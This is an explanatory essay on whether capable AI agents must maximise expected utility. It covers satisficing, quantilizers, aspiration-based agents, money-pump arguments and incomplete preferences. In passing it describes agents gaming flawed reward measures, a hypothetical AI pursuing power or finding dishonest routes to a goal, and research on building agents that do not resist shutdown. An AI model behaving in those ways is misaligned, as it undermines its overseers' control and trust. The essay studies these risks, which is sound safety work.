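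A goal can also spread to new situations without losing its stopping points. InstructGPT obeyed instructions in a new language, but it didn't start to want more instructions, and a request in French is no more ambitious than the same request in English. An agent that had learned to follow instructions everywhere would also follow an instruction to stop. It also isn't obvious which goals are simple for a mind that already has human concepts, because a concept like "errand" includes finishing. The example of approval is better evidence that goals grow in scale, but while some people crave the admiration of millions, many are content with that of their friends.

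Attempts to build in a ceiling deliberately face the same uncertainty. In a discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a critic thought the idea was better than average but would be surprised if anything like current techniques could make it hold in a superintelligent system. A defender was also unsure that it would hold far outside the training conditions, and claimed only that the chance was worth pursuing. So goals can plausibly grow in scale, but there is no good reason yet to think that they reliably lose their limits as they grow.

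### What is left of "whatever its values"

Suppose an agent's goal has no ceiling, it discounts the future more slowly than its resources can safely grow, it would pursue the goal in any circumstances, and it cares about little else. If more resources would bring more of what it is counting, it has a reason to build them up on a very large scale, and it is an open-ended maximiser in the sense that worries people. It hardly matters whether it is counting trees, paperclips or chess victories. The phrase "whatever its values" is therefore correct, but only about what the agent is counting, since the capped planter would still stop at 10,000 if she preferred tulips.

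What an agent wants does matter when its goal concerns power itself. Ngo gives the example of a highly agentic AI that might never seek influence because it wants to remain subordinate to humans. An AI that wanted power for its own sake would seek it even if power didn't help it achieve anything else.

The condition that the agent cares about little else is also hard to meet. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power, and from the much stronger claim that it will do so to a catastrophic degree. Most people want to be paid, but few are willing to rob banks and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

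The form of an agent's main goal partly determines whether such other values hold it back. If both planters were so averse to killing that they lost a million points for each death, but still gained one point per tree, the boundless planter would accept a plan that plants two million trees and kills one person, because it leaves her a million points ahead. The capped planter would refuse any such plan, because she can never gain more than 10,000 points from trees. Thorstad calls the danger in the first case "rapid swamping", and says that people who predict catastrophe need to show why developers would build and release agents whose values are so badly out of balance.

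Ngo and colleagues offer a reason to worry even about an agent with good secondary values. Suppose an AI wants to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its idea of honesty differs even slightly from ours, and it can think of a great many ways to make money, it will probably find some that are honest by its standards but dishonest by ours. The harder an agent pursues one goal, the more precisely its other values have to match ours. This applies mainly to goals with no upper limit, because an agent that needs only a modest sum is more likely to find an ordinary way to earn it before it finds a dishonest one that its values permit.

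The agent's position in the world matters as well as its goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues that the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals has some truth but may not predict much. Without knowing what an agent ultimately wants, we can't always say which of its options would give it more power. A planter choosing between a seat on the local council and a larger nursery would gain a different kind of influence from each. Tarsney finds that the claim is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which would include both kinds of influence.

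## The view that an agent can be ambitious without maximising

The capped planter stops at 10,000 trees, but until then she insists on the best available plan. Supporters of the third view think she could drop that requirement too. She could set a high standard, take the first plan that meets it, and still achieve a great deal. She would then be neither an expected utility maximiser nor an open-ended one, although, like everything else, she would still be maximising something in the as-if sense.

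### Simon's satisficer

Herbert Simon developed the idea of satisficing, or accepting an option that is good enough, in the 1950s to describe how people make decisions with limited knowledge and ability to calculate. His *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) gives the example of a man selling his house who regards any price above $15,000, his aspiration level, as satisfactory. If offers arrive one at a time and he has to accept or refuse each before he sees the next, he takes the first one above $15,000. He might get $25,000 by waiting, but he has no way of knowing that.

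The seller's aspiration level tends to rise if he finds satisfactory offers easily and to fall if he struggles to find any, and lowering it makes him more likely to sell eventually. He could also respond to a lack of offers by widening his search, perhaps by advertising in another town. Simon thought that people differ in how much they rely on each response, and that more persistent people mostly widen the search and keep their standard the same.

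Satisficing can save a lot of work. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, could unfold in about 10²⁴ legal ways. He could cut this to fewer than 100 lines of play in each of the two positions he tried by looking for a clearly winning position, without asking whether it was the best one. A satisficer can also apply several standards at once. Someone choosing a job can require a decent salary, a tolerable climate and pleasant work without deciding how much salary a degree of warmth is worth.

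In *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), Simon applied the idea to a simple creature that needs only food. It wanders until it sees some, then goes to it. If food is common enough, given how far the creature can see and how long it can go between meals, it will very probably survive without comparing one meal with another. Simon used the word "satisfice" for this kind of behaviour. How well a satisficer does depends on its surroundings as well as its abilities.

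### Saving effort and having enough

An economist might reply that the house seller is maximising once we count the cost of waiting and searching. Simon anticipated this reply and showed in an appendix how to calculate the best acceptance price for each day. It equals what the seller can expect to get if he refuses today's offers and sets the best price on each later day.

For example, suppose the boundless planter receives one offer a day for three days and can accept only one. Each offer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10,000 trees. On the third day she has to take whatever she is offered, which will be 5,000 trees on average, so on the second day she should refuse anything below 5,000. Half the time she will accept the second offer, averaging 7,500 trees, and otherwise she can expect 5,000 from the third. If she refuses the first offer, she can therefore expect 6,250 trees,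 so on the first day she should refuse anything below that. No other policy would bring her more trees on average. If each tree is worth the same to her, she is therefore an expected utility maximiser, even though she looks like a satisficer whose aspirations fall from day to day.

Simon answered that the seller needs almost complete information about future offers to do this calculation. Most sellers don't have it. They start with a high price, see what people offer and adjust until they accept something. We could still call this maximising if we include the costs of searching and thinking, but Simon pointed out that people don't generally know those costs. Working them out would also take effort.

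Other satisficers are content with enough even when getting more takes no extra effort. Suppose a manager with an aspiration level of 8,000 trees is about to sign a contract for 8,500 when she happens to see another offer, for 9,500 trees on the same terms. If she had stopped looking only to save effort, she will take the better offer, because finding it took none, but if she thinks 8,500 trees are enough, she may still sign the first contract.

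The philosopher Michael Slote defended this second attitude in *Beyond Optimizing* (1989). He imagined someone at work in the afternoon, with a fridge of free snacks beside the desk. This person would enjoy a snack and isn't on a diet, but feels no need for one and doesn't take one. Slote saw nothing irrational in this. Critics reply that if the person thinks having the snack would be better overall, it is odd to turn it down for no reason, and if not, turning it down is simply choosing the preferred option.

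The same reply applies to the manager. If trees beyond 8,000 don't matter to her, her goal has a ceiling, like the capped planter's, and we don't need a separate theory to explain why she ignores the second envelope. If they do matter, she seems to need a reason for refusing them. She might escape the dilemma if her preferences are incomplete, but it is hard to see why someone who likes trees would be undecided between contracts that differ only in the number of trees.

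A satisficer's motive strongly affects how it would behave if it became much more capable. An agent that stops searching to save effort will search longer as searching gets easier. If it could examine a million plans in a second, saving effort would give it little reason to stop at the first good one, and it would behave much like an expected utility maximiser. An agent that is content with enough has no such reason to change. The third view therefore depends mainly on this second motive, which is also harder to defend.

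### How a satisficer can have large ambitions

Simon's account allows the aspiration level to be high. A charity could refuse any plan that isn't likely to end malaria within thirty years. That would be an extremely ambitious standard, and probably none of the first hundred plans would meet it. If the charity were persistent in Simon's sense, it would keep looking without lowering its standard. But once it found a plan that met the standard, it would start work without checking whether another plan could end malaria in twenty-eight years.

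A very high standard can leave little difference between satisficing and maximising. If only one plan would end malaria in time, a satisficer whose standard is to end malaria in time has to find the same plan as a maximiser. The two behave differently only if several plans are good enough.

An agent can also become more ambitious by raising its aspirations when it succeeds. Suppose a manager plants 10,000 trees in her first year and raises her target by 10% after every success. After fifty successes her target will be about 1.2 million trees a year, although she has never looked for the best plan. She isn't an expected utility maximiser, but if her target always rises, she is an open-ended maximiser. Simon's satisficer is less likely to become one, because its aspirations fall again when success becomes difficult. But a capable agent might not find success difficult for a very long time.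 A fixed standard is safer in this respect, even if it is very high.

### High standards and exhaustive search in people

Psychologists have studied whether some people habitually look for the best option while others settle for good enough. Sheena Iyengar, Rachael Wells and Barry Schwartz (2006), in *Doing Better but Feeling Worse*, followed 548 students looking for jobs as they finished university. The students with stronger maximising tendencies found jobs with starting salaries about 20% higher, but they were less satisfied with those jobs. The study doesn't establish that looking for the best job caused either result, since the two groups may have differed in other ways. It does suggest that settling for a good enough job can mean lower pay.

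The questionnaires that psychologists first used to identify maximisers mixed several traits. Gergana Nenkov and colleagues (2008) analysed one of them and found three: searching through many alternatives, finding decisions difficult, and having high standards. A person can have high standards without the other two traits. For example, someone might insist on an excellent flat and take the first excellent one she sees.

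In *Are Maximizers Really Unhappy?*, Dalia Diab, Michael Gillespie and Scott Highhouse (2008) asked whether the unhappiness linked to maximising came from maximising itself or from how earlier researchers had measured maximising. They wrote a new questionnaire about the general tendency to want the best, and found no link between high scores and dissatisfaction with life. So people can apparently have high standards without the anxious searching that psychologists had associated with maximising. But these studies rely on how people describe themselves, and people who say they want the best may still stop looking early.

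### Quantilizers

A satisficer might choose any plan that meets its standard, including a terrible one. If the standard is 8,000 trees, a plan that plants 20,000 by driving out a village is good enough. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an agent called a quantilizer to make such choices less likely. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as a way of making satisficing precise. A quantilizer makes a decision in four steps:

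1. It starts with a range of actions that people trust, such as those a human might take, with a probability for each.
2. It ranks these actions by expected utility.
3. It keeps only the top fraction, q, of the range.
4. It picks one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

Suppose human managers are equally likely to propose any of 10,000 planting plans, and the numbers of trees expected from the plans are spread evenly from 0 to 10,000. The plan expected to produce the most trees would use an invasive species that ruins the valley, but the utility function counts only trees.

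| How the agent chooses | Average number of trees promised | Chance of ruining the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a random human plan (q = 1) | 5,000 | 0.01% |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 9,500 | 0.1% |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 9,950 | 1% |
| Takes the highest-ranked plan | 10,000 | 100% |

The quantilizer gets nearly all the benefit of maximising with much less of the risk. This works because the actions it keeps had a total probability of q to begin with. When it discards the rest, the probability of any action rises to at most 1/q times what it was. If D(a) is the original probability of action a, Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer chooses it, and c(a) is any harm it does, which can't be negative, then

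$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

With q = 0.01, the expected harm is at most 100 times what it would be if the agent had copied the trusted range. The method's main attraction is that this limit holds even if nobody knows in advance what the harm would be. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit expected harm in this way. According to *Explained simply*, an online discussion of the idea, this makes quantilizing a sensible choice when people can specify safe behaviour but know nothing about the possible harm except that it is never negative.

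The limit depends on how safe the trusted range is. If the ordinary actions in it already carry a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise that to one in ten. A quantilizer also never chooses an action outside its range. If no human has thought of a way to stabilise the climate, a quantilizer that chooses among the plans humans would think of won't find one either.

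MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave poorly when they make repeated decisions, which is a serious drawback for long-term goals. For example, suppose a catastrophe requires a sequence of ten unusual steps, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses each step separately. Each step could become ten times as likely, so the whole sequence could become ten billion times as likely. Applying the method once, to complete plans, would avoid this multiplication, but the number of possible plans quickly becomes too large to examine.

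Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, identified a further condition for the guarantee to hold, which is that whatever the utility function leaves out can only make things worse, or at most slightly better. Suppose instead that the function ignores wonderful side effects of some human plans and terrible side effects of others, and that these balance out on average. The wonderful plans might all rank low and the terrible ones high. The quantilizer would then keep only the terrible plans, so copying humans would be safer.

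Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple computer games, each with a flawed measure of success. In one, a figure was supposed to hop forwards, but the measure rewarded it for leaning forwards, and an agent trained to maximise the measure leaned until it fell over. Carey built the quantilizers by training them to imitate the highest-scoring human attempts. They did better at the real task than the maximisers in all three games. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of humans only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, and one of those was a pinball game, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied.

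Nobody has yet shown how to do the same with an advanced system. A comment on Forethought's newsletter describes training a quantilizer as an open problem. When developers train language models on human feedback, they already use a looser version of the idea, usually penalising a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. This discourages strange actions but doesn't give Taylor's guarantee.

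### Aspiration-based agents

A quantilizer still ranks actions by a function on which higher is always better. The SatisfIA project, whose researchers include Jobst Heitzig, aims to avoid such functions. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* explains that its members doubt anyone could write a function that a very powerful agent could safely maximise. They instead give the agent a target, such as a global temperature, and don't assume that more or less of the measured quantity is better.

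In the simplest design, the agent tries to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target. An ordinary satisficer, by contrast, accepts anything at or above its standard and may go far beyond it. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* illustrates the method with a household robot shopping for apples. The robot can walk to the market, take public transport, which has a two in three chance of arriving before the market closes, or stay at home. At the market it can buy three apples or six. Suppose its target is 2.5 apples on average.

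For each action, the robot first works out the smallest and largest number of apples it could expect afterwards. It then sets its target for that action to the possible value closest to 2.5.

| Action | Smallest expected number | Largest expected number | New target after this action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Public transport | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Next, it picks one action whose new target is no higher than 2.5 and one whose new target is no lower. If it picks staying at home and walking, it chooses between them at random, with a five in six chance of walking. It buys three apples if it walks and none if it stays at home, so it buys 5/6 × 3 = 2.5 apples on average.

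If the robot picks staying at home and public transport, it is certain to take public transport, because that action's new target is exactly 2.5. This is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if the robot reaches the market, it aims for a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It gets this average by buying three apples with probability 3/4 and six with probability 1/4. If the market has closed, it goes home with nothing, so its overall average is again 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5. In longer tasks, the robot repeats these steps at every decision, adjusting its target for good or bad luck. The project proved that this always produces the right average if the target is achievable and the agent's model of the world is correct.

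This agent isn't an expected utility maximiser. Neither staying at home nor walking to buy three apples meets its target, but choosing between them at random does. An expected utility maximiser values a random choice between two options at an average of their values, so it never values the random choice more than the better option.

The argument from remaining doubt is also weaker here, because the designers can make the target a probability of success, such as 95%. An agent that aims for exactly 95% has no reason to keep checking its trees once it reaches that figure, since a higher probability would also miss the target.

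But an agent that hits the right average can still be unsafe. In the project's example, an agent has to return the Earth to its pre-industrial temperature. It could get the average right by choosing at random between causing an ice age and causing runaway global warming. Errors can even out for a household that buys apples every week, but not for the climate. The robot's method tends to avoid such extremes because it looks for intermediate actions and adjusts its target as it goes. It also lets the agent choose which pair of actions to consider, and the researchers hope to use this freedom to add safety rules, such as preferring actions that change the world less.

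*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to several quantities at once. For example, a shopper might have to buy ten pieces of fruit for no more than a euro each. The agent never combines the quantities into a single score, much as Simon's job-seeker never converts climate into salary. The forest keeper could use such an agent to keep the forest healthy, the budget within limits and the neighbours' land untouched, but she would have to list all three.

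The proof covers only worlds with a finite number of states, in which the agent never returns to an earlier state and can predict the probability of every result. The researchers also assume that programmers write the decision method directly into the agent. This rules out systems in which a single large neural network learns to make the decisions, such as today's language models. In 2024, the project described itself as exploratory, without clear conclusions. It also set aside the possibility that an agent might get someone else to maximise on its behalf. (A related worry is that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximiser.)

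### Goals that leave no best option

Some goals make maximising impossible. The philosopher John Pollock (1983) imagined an immortal person with a bottle of wine that goes on improving for ever. She would always do better to open it later, but if she always waits, she never drinks it, which is the worst result. Cliff Landesman's *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?* (1995) raises the same problem for a fund that can always do more good by growing for another year. If the trustees always choose the better option, the fund never helps anyone.

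The patient planter, who always does better by saving for another year, is in the same position. We can't say that she should choose the date with the highest expected utility, because there is no such date. But she can satisfice by deciding that a million trees are enough and planting once she can buy that many. If her fund would buy 10,000 trees today and grows by 5% a year, that will take 95 years.

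Her choice of a million is somewhat arbitrary, since two million would have been better by her own standards. But any agent in her position has to stop somewhere or get nothing, so in these cases it isn't a mistake to accept less than the agent could have had. This gives the satisficer a partial answer to Slote's critics, who assume that an agent always has reason to reject an option when a better one is available.

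Such cases may be rare, because people die, funds stop growing and land runs out. If the planter knew that her fund would stop growing after 200 years, she would have a best planting date again. The examples show that a goal without a ceiling can make it impossible to maximise expected utility, but they don't show that satisficing is reasonable when the agent can easily find the best option.

### Whether satisficers achieve less

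The obvious objection is that agents that settle for enough will achieve less than agents that don't. People who favour satisficing partly accept this. MIRI expects it to reduce the benefits of very capable AI systems as well as the risks. The students who looked hardest for the best job also did earn more.

The loss can be small, though, if the standard is high. Suppose a manager examines plans one at a time, each equally likely to yield anything from 0 to 10,000 trees. With a standard of 9,000, she will look at ten plans on average and get about 9,500 trees. With a standard of 9,900, she will look at a hundred plans on average and get about 9,950. Examining the extra ninety plans gains her only about 450 trees and takes time she could have spent planting.

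Maximising a flawed measure can also produce worse results. Carey trained agents to do this, and they scored well on the measure but badly at the actual games. If a planter's utility function leaves out something important, getting the highest possible score may be worse than getting a good one. This argument weakens as the function improves, and an agent with a perfect function would lose nothing by maximising it.

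The objection is strongest when a few options are vastly better than the rest. Suppose one plan in 200 would yield a million trees, and the others are as before. With a standard of 9,000, the manager has about a one in twenty chance of finding a million-tree plan before she stops. With a standard of a million, she would find one after about 200 attempts on average, and the search might well be worth the effort. But she has to know or suspect that such plans exist, and if she has settled for 9,000 trees every year, she may never have looked at enough plans to find out.

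## Whether consistent choice requires maximising

A satisficer who settles for 9,000 trees may miss a much better plan, but she hasn't wasted anything she had. Critics of satisficing make a more serious charge, which is that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility can be led, by her own preferences, to pay for nothing. If they are right, the ambitious satisficer is making a mistake that a more competent agent would correct. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

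1. A highly competent agent will not accept a sure loss.
2. Any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will accept a sure loss in some situations.
3. Therefore, a highly competent agent will maximise expected utility.

An agent suffers a sure loss when it ends up with something worse, by its own standards, than it could have had by choosing differently, and better in no respect. Someone who makes a sensible bet and loses hasn't suffered a sure loss, because she might have won. "Maximise" here means maximise expected utility in the constructivist sense, which requires only that the agent's preferences fit some utility function.

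### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The second premise usually rests on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives the theorem's four conditions, or axioms, roughly as follows:

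- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when A is likely enough, but not when C is likely enough.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, provided that it gets the same thing otherwise.

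Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function U such that, for any lotteries X and Y,

$$X \succeq Y \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \sum_o P_X(o)\,U(o) \ge \sum_o P_Y(o)\,U(o).$$

The symbol on the left means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y.

The numbers come from comparing outcomes with gambles. Suppose a planter's best outcome is 10,000 trees, which we score as 1, and her worst is no trees, which we score as 0. To score 4,000 trees, we look for a gamble between the best and worst outcomes that she likes exactly as much as 4,000 trees for certain. Completeness and continuity, together with the other axioms, guarantee that there is one. If that gamble gives her a 70% chance of 10,000 trees and a 30% chance of none, 4,000 trees score 0.7.

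Suppose she faces an even chance of 4,000 or 10,000 trees. Independence lets us replace the 4,000 trees with the gamble she likes equally well. Her chance of 10,000 trees is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85, which is also the expected utility of the lottery. We can convert any other lottery in the same way, and she will prefer whichever gives her the higher chance of the best outcome.

This proof shows what follows if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms. It doesn't show that an agent loses out, to swindlers or otherwise, by breaking them, so the second premise needs a separate argument for that.

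### Money pumps

The usual argument is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off. Suppose a manager owns plot A. She prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will always pay £1 to exchange a plot for one she prefers.

| Trade | Why she accepts | Plot she then owns | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | A | £0 |
| A for C | She prefers C to A | C | £1 |
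| C for B | She prefers B to C | B | £2 |
| B for A | She prefers A to B | A | £3 |

She has her original plot back and is £3 poorer. She could protect herself by resolving in advance to stop after two trades, but then she would have to turn down a plot she prefers to the one she owns.

An agent that breaks independence can also lose money. Suppose the manager prefers a contract with the Ash nursery to one with the Birch nursery, but prefers an even chance of the Birch contract to an even chance of the Ash contract. She holds a ticket that gives her the Ash contract if a coin lands heads. She pays £1 to exchange it for a Birch ticket. If the coin lands heads, she pays another £1 to exchange the Birch contract for the Ash one. Either way she ends up with what her first ticket would have given her, and is £1 or £2 poorer. (A manager who looked ahead might refuse the first exchange, so philosophers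 who defend independence use more elaborate sequences.)

Continuity is harder to defend in this way. According to Bales, the closest anyone has come is to show that some agents who break it will pay a fixed amount, say a penny, to avoid an arbitrarily small risk. This isn't a sure loss, because the penny buys a reduction in risk, though paying it may seem foolish. An AI that regarded infinite suffering as infinitely bad might behave like this. A swindler could ask it for £100 to prevent such suffering, but the AI would have to consider whether he was lying and whether the £100 could do more good elsewhere. Bales suggests that we could keep continuity as a simplifying assumption, or drop it and use a more general mathematical model. That model might rule out too little behaviour to be useful.

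Obeying the axioms may not prevent every bad choice either. Another theorem, by the statistician Leonard Savage, derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (2026) argues that an agent can satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still be indifferent between an option and one that is plainly better.

Suppose, for example, that a machine picks a positive whole number. Savage's theory allows an agent to give each number a probability of zero while being certain that some number will come up. One plan pays £10. Another pays £10 plus 1/n pounds if the number is n, so it pays more whatever happens. But the bonus is larger than a thousandth of a pound only for the first 999 numbers, which together have a probability of zero. The expected bonus therefore can't be more than a thousandth of a pound. The same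 reasoning works for any smaller amount, so the expected bonus is zero and the agent is indifferent between the plans. *Savage Without Monotonicity*, a 2026 conference paper, describes the same kind of tie.

This result matters little for practical predictions. The usual modern theory of probability doesn't let infinitely many zero probabilities add up to one, so adopting it removes the problem, although it means giving up Savage's aim of covering every conceivable option. The result still counts against the most general form of the claim that obeying the axioms protects an agent from bad choices.

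### Options that an agent doesn't rank

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley argues that the second premise is false and that none of the theorems people cite for it supports it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage aren't about losses. Dutch book arguments show that people with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that lose whatever happens, but these arguments restrict beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem is about avoiding inferior strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

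Thornley mainly challenges the assumption that preferences are complete. If an agent has incomplete preferences, like the person choosing between forestry and law, a small improvement to one option needn't make the agent prefer it.

For example, suppose a manager has one of three projects to choose:

- A restores an oak wood and leaves £1,000 in the fund.
- A− restores the same wood and leaves £900.
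- B restores a marsh.

Suppose an agent prefers A to A− but doesn't rank either of them against B. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to give B the same score as both A and A−. A and A− would then have the same score, even though the agent prefers A.

Suppose she holds A, and someone offers her B in exchange. She doesn't prefer A to B, so she may accept. The same person then offers her A− for B, and she may accept that too. If she makes both trades, she falls into what is called the money pump for incomplete preferences: she has lost £100 and gained nothing.

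But her preferences don't force her to make the second exchange. She can keep the marsh, which she regards as no worse than the wood. Thornley proposes that agents like her follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one they turned down earlier. She has turned down A, so she will refuse A−. She can therefore escape without acting against any preference, whereas the manager with circular preferences could escape only by refusing a plot she preferred.

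Thornley also proves that the policy never conflicts with the agent's preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. If Y is worse than X, the policy requires the agent to choose Z. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then Z would also be worse than X, and the agent would have foreseen that giving up X could lead only to something worse. It would therefore have kept X and never faced the choice between Y and Z.

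So an agent can avoid the sure loss without being an expected utility maximiser. Without completeness, the arguments for the other three axioms may fail too. The most thorough defence of money pumps is a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, and Thornley points out that its arguments for those axioms all assume completeness. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Thornley's post with a short proof that an agent that can't be money-pumped has no circular preferences. Thornley accepted the proof, but pointed out that the theorem's transitivity axiom requires more than the absence of circular preferences. The two largely agreed about the mathematics. Shah thought that people had already made the underlying criticism and that the claim "there are no coherence theorems" depended on an odd definition of "coherence theorem".

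Incomplete preferences do have a drawback, because they can lead an agent to choose a gamble over a safe option even though it prefers none of the gamble's possible results to that option. Suppose a planter cares about oaks and pines but has no exchange rate between them, so she prefers one outcome to another only if it has more of one kind of tree and at least as many of the other. She can have 100 of each for certain, or toss a coin that gives her either 220 oaks or 220 pines. The coin toss averages 110 of each, so she prefers it if she judges gambles by their averages, as writers on incomplete preferences often assume. But she doesn't prefer 220 oaks alone, or 220 pines alone, to 100 of each.

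*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that this difficulty is general. An agent whose preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options must either break independence or sometimes prefer a gamble of this strange kind. Giving up completeness can therefore force an agent to give up something else that seems sensible, though this isn't a sure loss.

### Whether agents would fill the gaps

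John Wentworth once thought that incomplete preferences were harmless, but in *Why Not Subagents?* he and David Lorell argue that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them. In their example, two friends, John and David, share a pizza and exchange it for another only if both agree.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
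| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom but don't rank anchovy against either. John vetoes any trade of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any trade of anchovy for pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom even when two trades would have got them pepperoni.

Suppose that on 50 evenings they have a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy, and on another 50 they have an anchovy pizza and can swap it for pepperoni. If they keep their vetoes, they eat 50 mushroom pizzas and 50 anchovy ones. If both give up their vetoes, they eat 50 anchovy and 50 pepperoni, and each gains 50 points in total.

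The deal needs adjusting if the two kinds of opportunity aren't equally common. With 20 mushroom evenings and 80 anchovy evenings, David would lose 40 points if both vetoes were given up. But he could give up his veto on only a randomly chosen quarter of the anchovy evenings. They would then eat anchovy 80 times, as before, and pepperoni instead of mushroom 20 times, so each would gain 20 points.

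Wentworth and Lorell think the same reasoning applies to a single agent that accepts a trade only if it satisfies several internal standards. Such an agent would do better by all of them if it committed to a complete ranking. They present this as an outline, not a rigorous proof, and list several weaknesses. For example, the argument assumes that the friends think ahead when they make the deal but not when they trade, and that they agree about which offers are likely. The resulting utility function also ranks only outcomes. To show that the agent maximises expected utility, the argument would have to cover preferences between gambles too.

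Thornley answered in the discussion of *Why not subagents* that the friends lose out because they are short-sighted. An agent that could foresee the pepperoni would accept the anchovy first, without needing a contract. If it couldn't foresee the pepperoni, it wouldn't know it had missed anything, so it would have no reason to change its preferences. A far-sighted designer might still complete a short-sighted agent's preferences for it, but that is different from competent agents correcting themselves.

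Wentworth objected that real agents can plan ahead without knowing which offers they will receive. Thornley replied that such an agent can treat the exchange as a gamble. If there is an even chance that someone will later offer pepperoni, the agent can compare keeping the mushroom pizza with a gamble between pepperoni and anchovy. It will make the exchange if it prefers the gamble, and if it has no preference, keeping the mushroom pizza isn't a mistake.

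Another participant was unconvinced, because the gamble leads either to pepperoni, which is better than mushroom, or to anchovy, which the agent doesn't rank against mushroom. So it seems that the agent should always take the gamble. More generally, an agent should, it seems, prefer one gamble to another if the first might turn out better and can't turn out worse, counting unranked outcomes as not worse. But this principle leads to circular preferences. Suppose the forest manager has three tickets whose prizes depend on the roll of a die, and A+ is the oak wood with an extra £100.

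| Ticket | Die shows 1 or 2 | Die shows 3 or 4 | Die shows 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A+ | B | A |
| Y | A | A+ | B |
| Z | B | A | A+ |

X's prize is better than Y's if the die shows 1 or 2, and otherwise she doesn't rank the two prizes, so the principle requires her to prefer X to Y. For the same reason, it requires her to prefer Y to Z and Z to X, which would expose her to the first money pump. Thornley seems right to reject the principle.

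Thornley conceded a more serious problem. An agent with incomplete preferences may have no reason to keep the gaps, even if it has no reason to fill them. If the manager came to prefer the marsh to the wood, she would start choosing the marsh, and her present preferences give her no reason to object. Thornley called this a serious limitation, because he hopes to use such gaps to build AI systems that don't resist being switched off. His policy itself might also fill some gaps, since every option the agent turns down restricts what it can choose later. He thought this process might take a very long time or never finish.

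If agents are indifferent to the gaps in their preferences, whether the gaps survive probably depends on how people build and train the agents. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the usual way of collecting data on human preferences, in which developers ask people which of two answers is better and don't let them reply that the two aren't comparable. A system could learn complete preferences from such data even though the people who supplied it didn't have them. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that AI agents, unlike people, can't tell a hard choice from a tie. If these papers are right, AI agents might end up with complete preferences without ever facing a money pump.

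### Whether competent agents avoid every sure loss

Bales suspects that the money-pump argument against incomplete preferences works, at least for predicting behaviour, although he doesn't argue the point. His most distinctive objection is instead to the first premise, that a highly competent agent will never accept a sure loss.

Companies face strong pressure to make good decisions, yet many boards vote by majority, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three sites in the order Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Different majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Such a board is open to a money pump, but companies still use majority votes. Presumably the danger is small in practice, or voting has benefits that outweigh it.

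Bales gives several reasons why the danger might also be small for an advanced AI. A swindler would have to know about the flaw in the AI's preferences, want to exploit it and control the things the AI wanted to trade. Even if the AI removed the flaw, the swindler could still lie to it, threaten it or use his better knowledge of the stock market, because satisfying the axioms protects an agent only from losses that come from the structure of its own preferences.

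Maximising expected utility also takes effort that the agent could spend on something else, such as learning about the stock market. Calculating expected utility quickly becomes impossible as the number of options grows. A manager deciding whether to fund each of 40 projects has more than a trillion combinations to compare. She could group similar projects, but she would lose detail. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly argues that maximising expected utility isn't always a sensible use of limited resources.

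An AI might dislike the results of correcting itself. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor whose preferences are consistent and rank A above C. The successor would pay to exchange C for A. The original AI prefers C to A, so it would regard this as paying for something worse.

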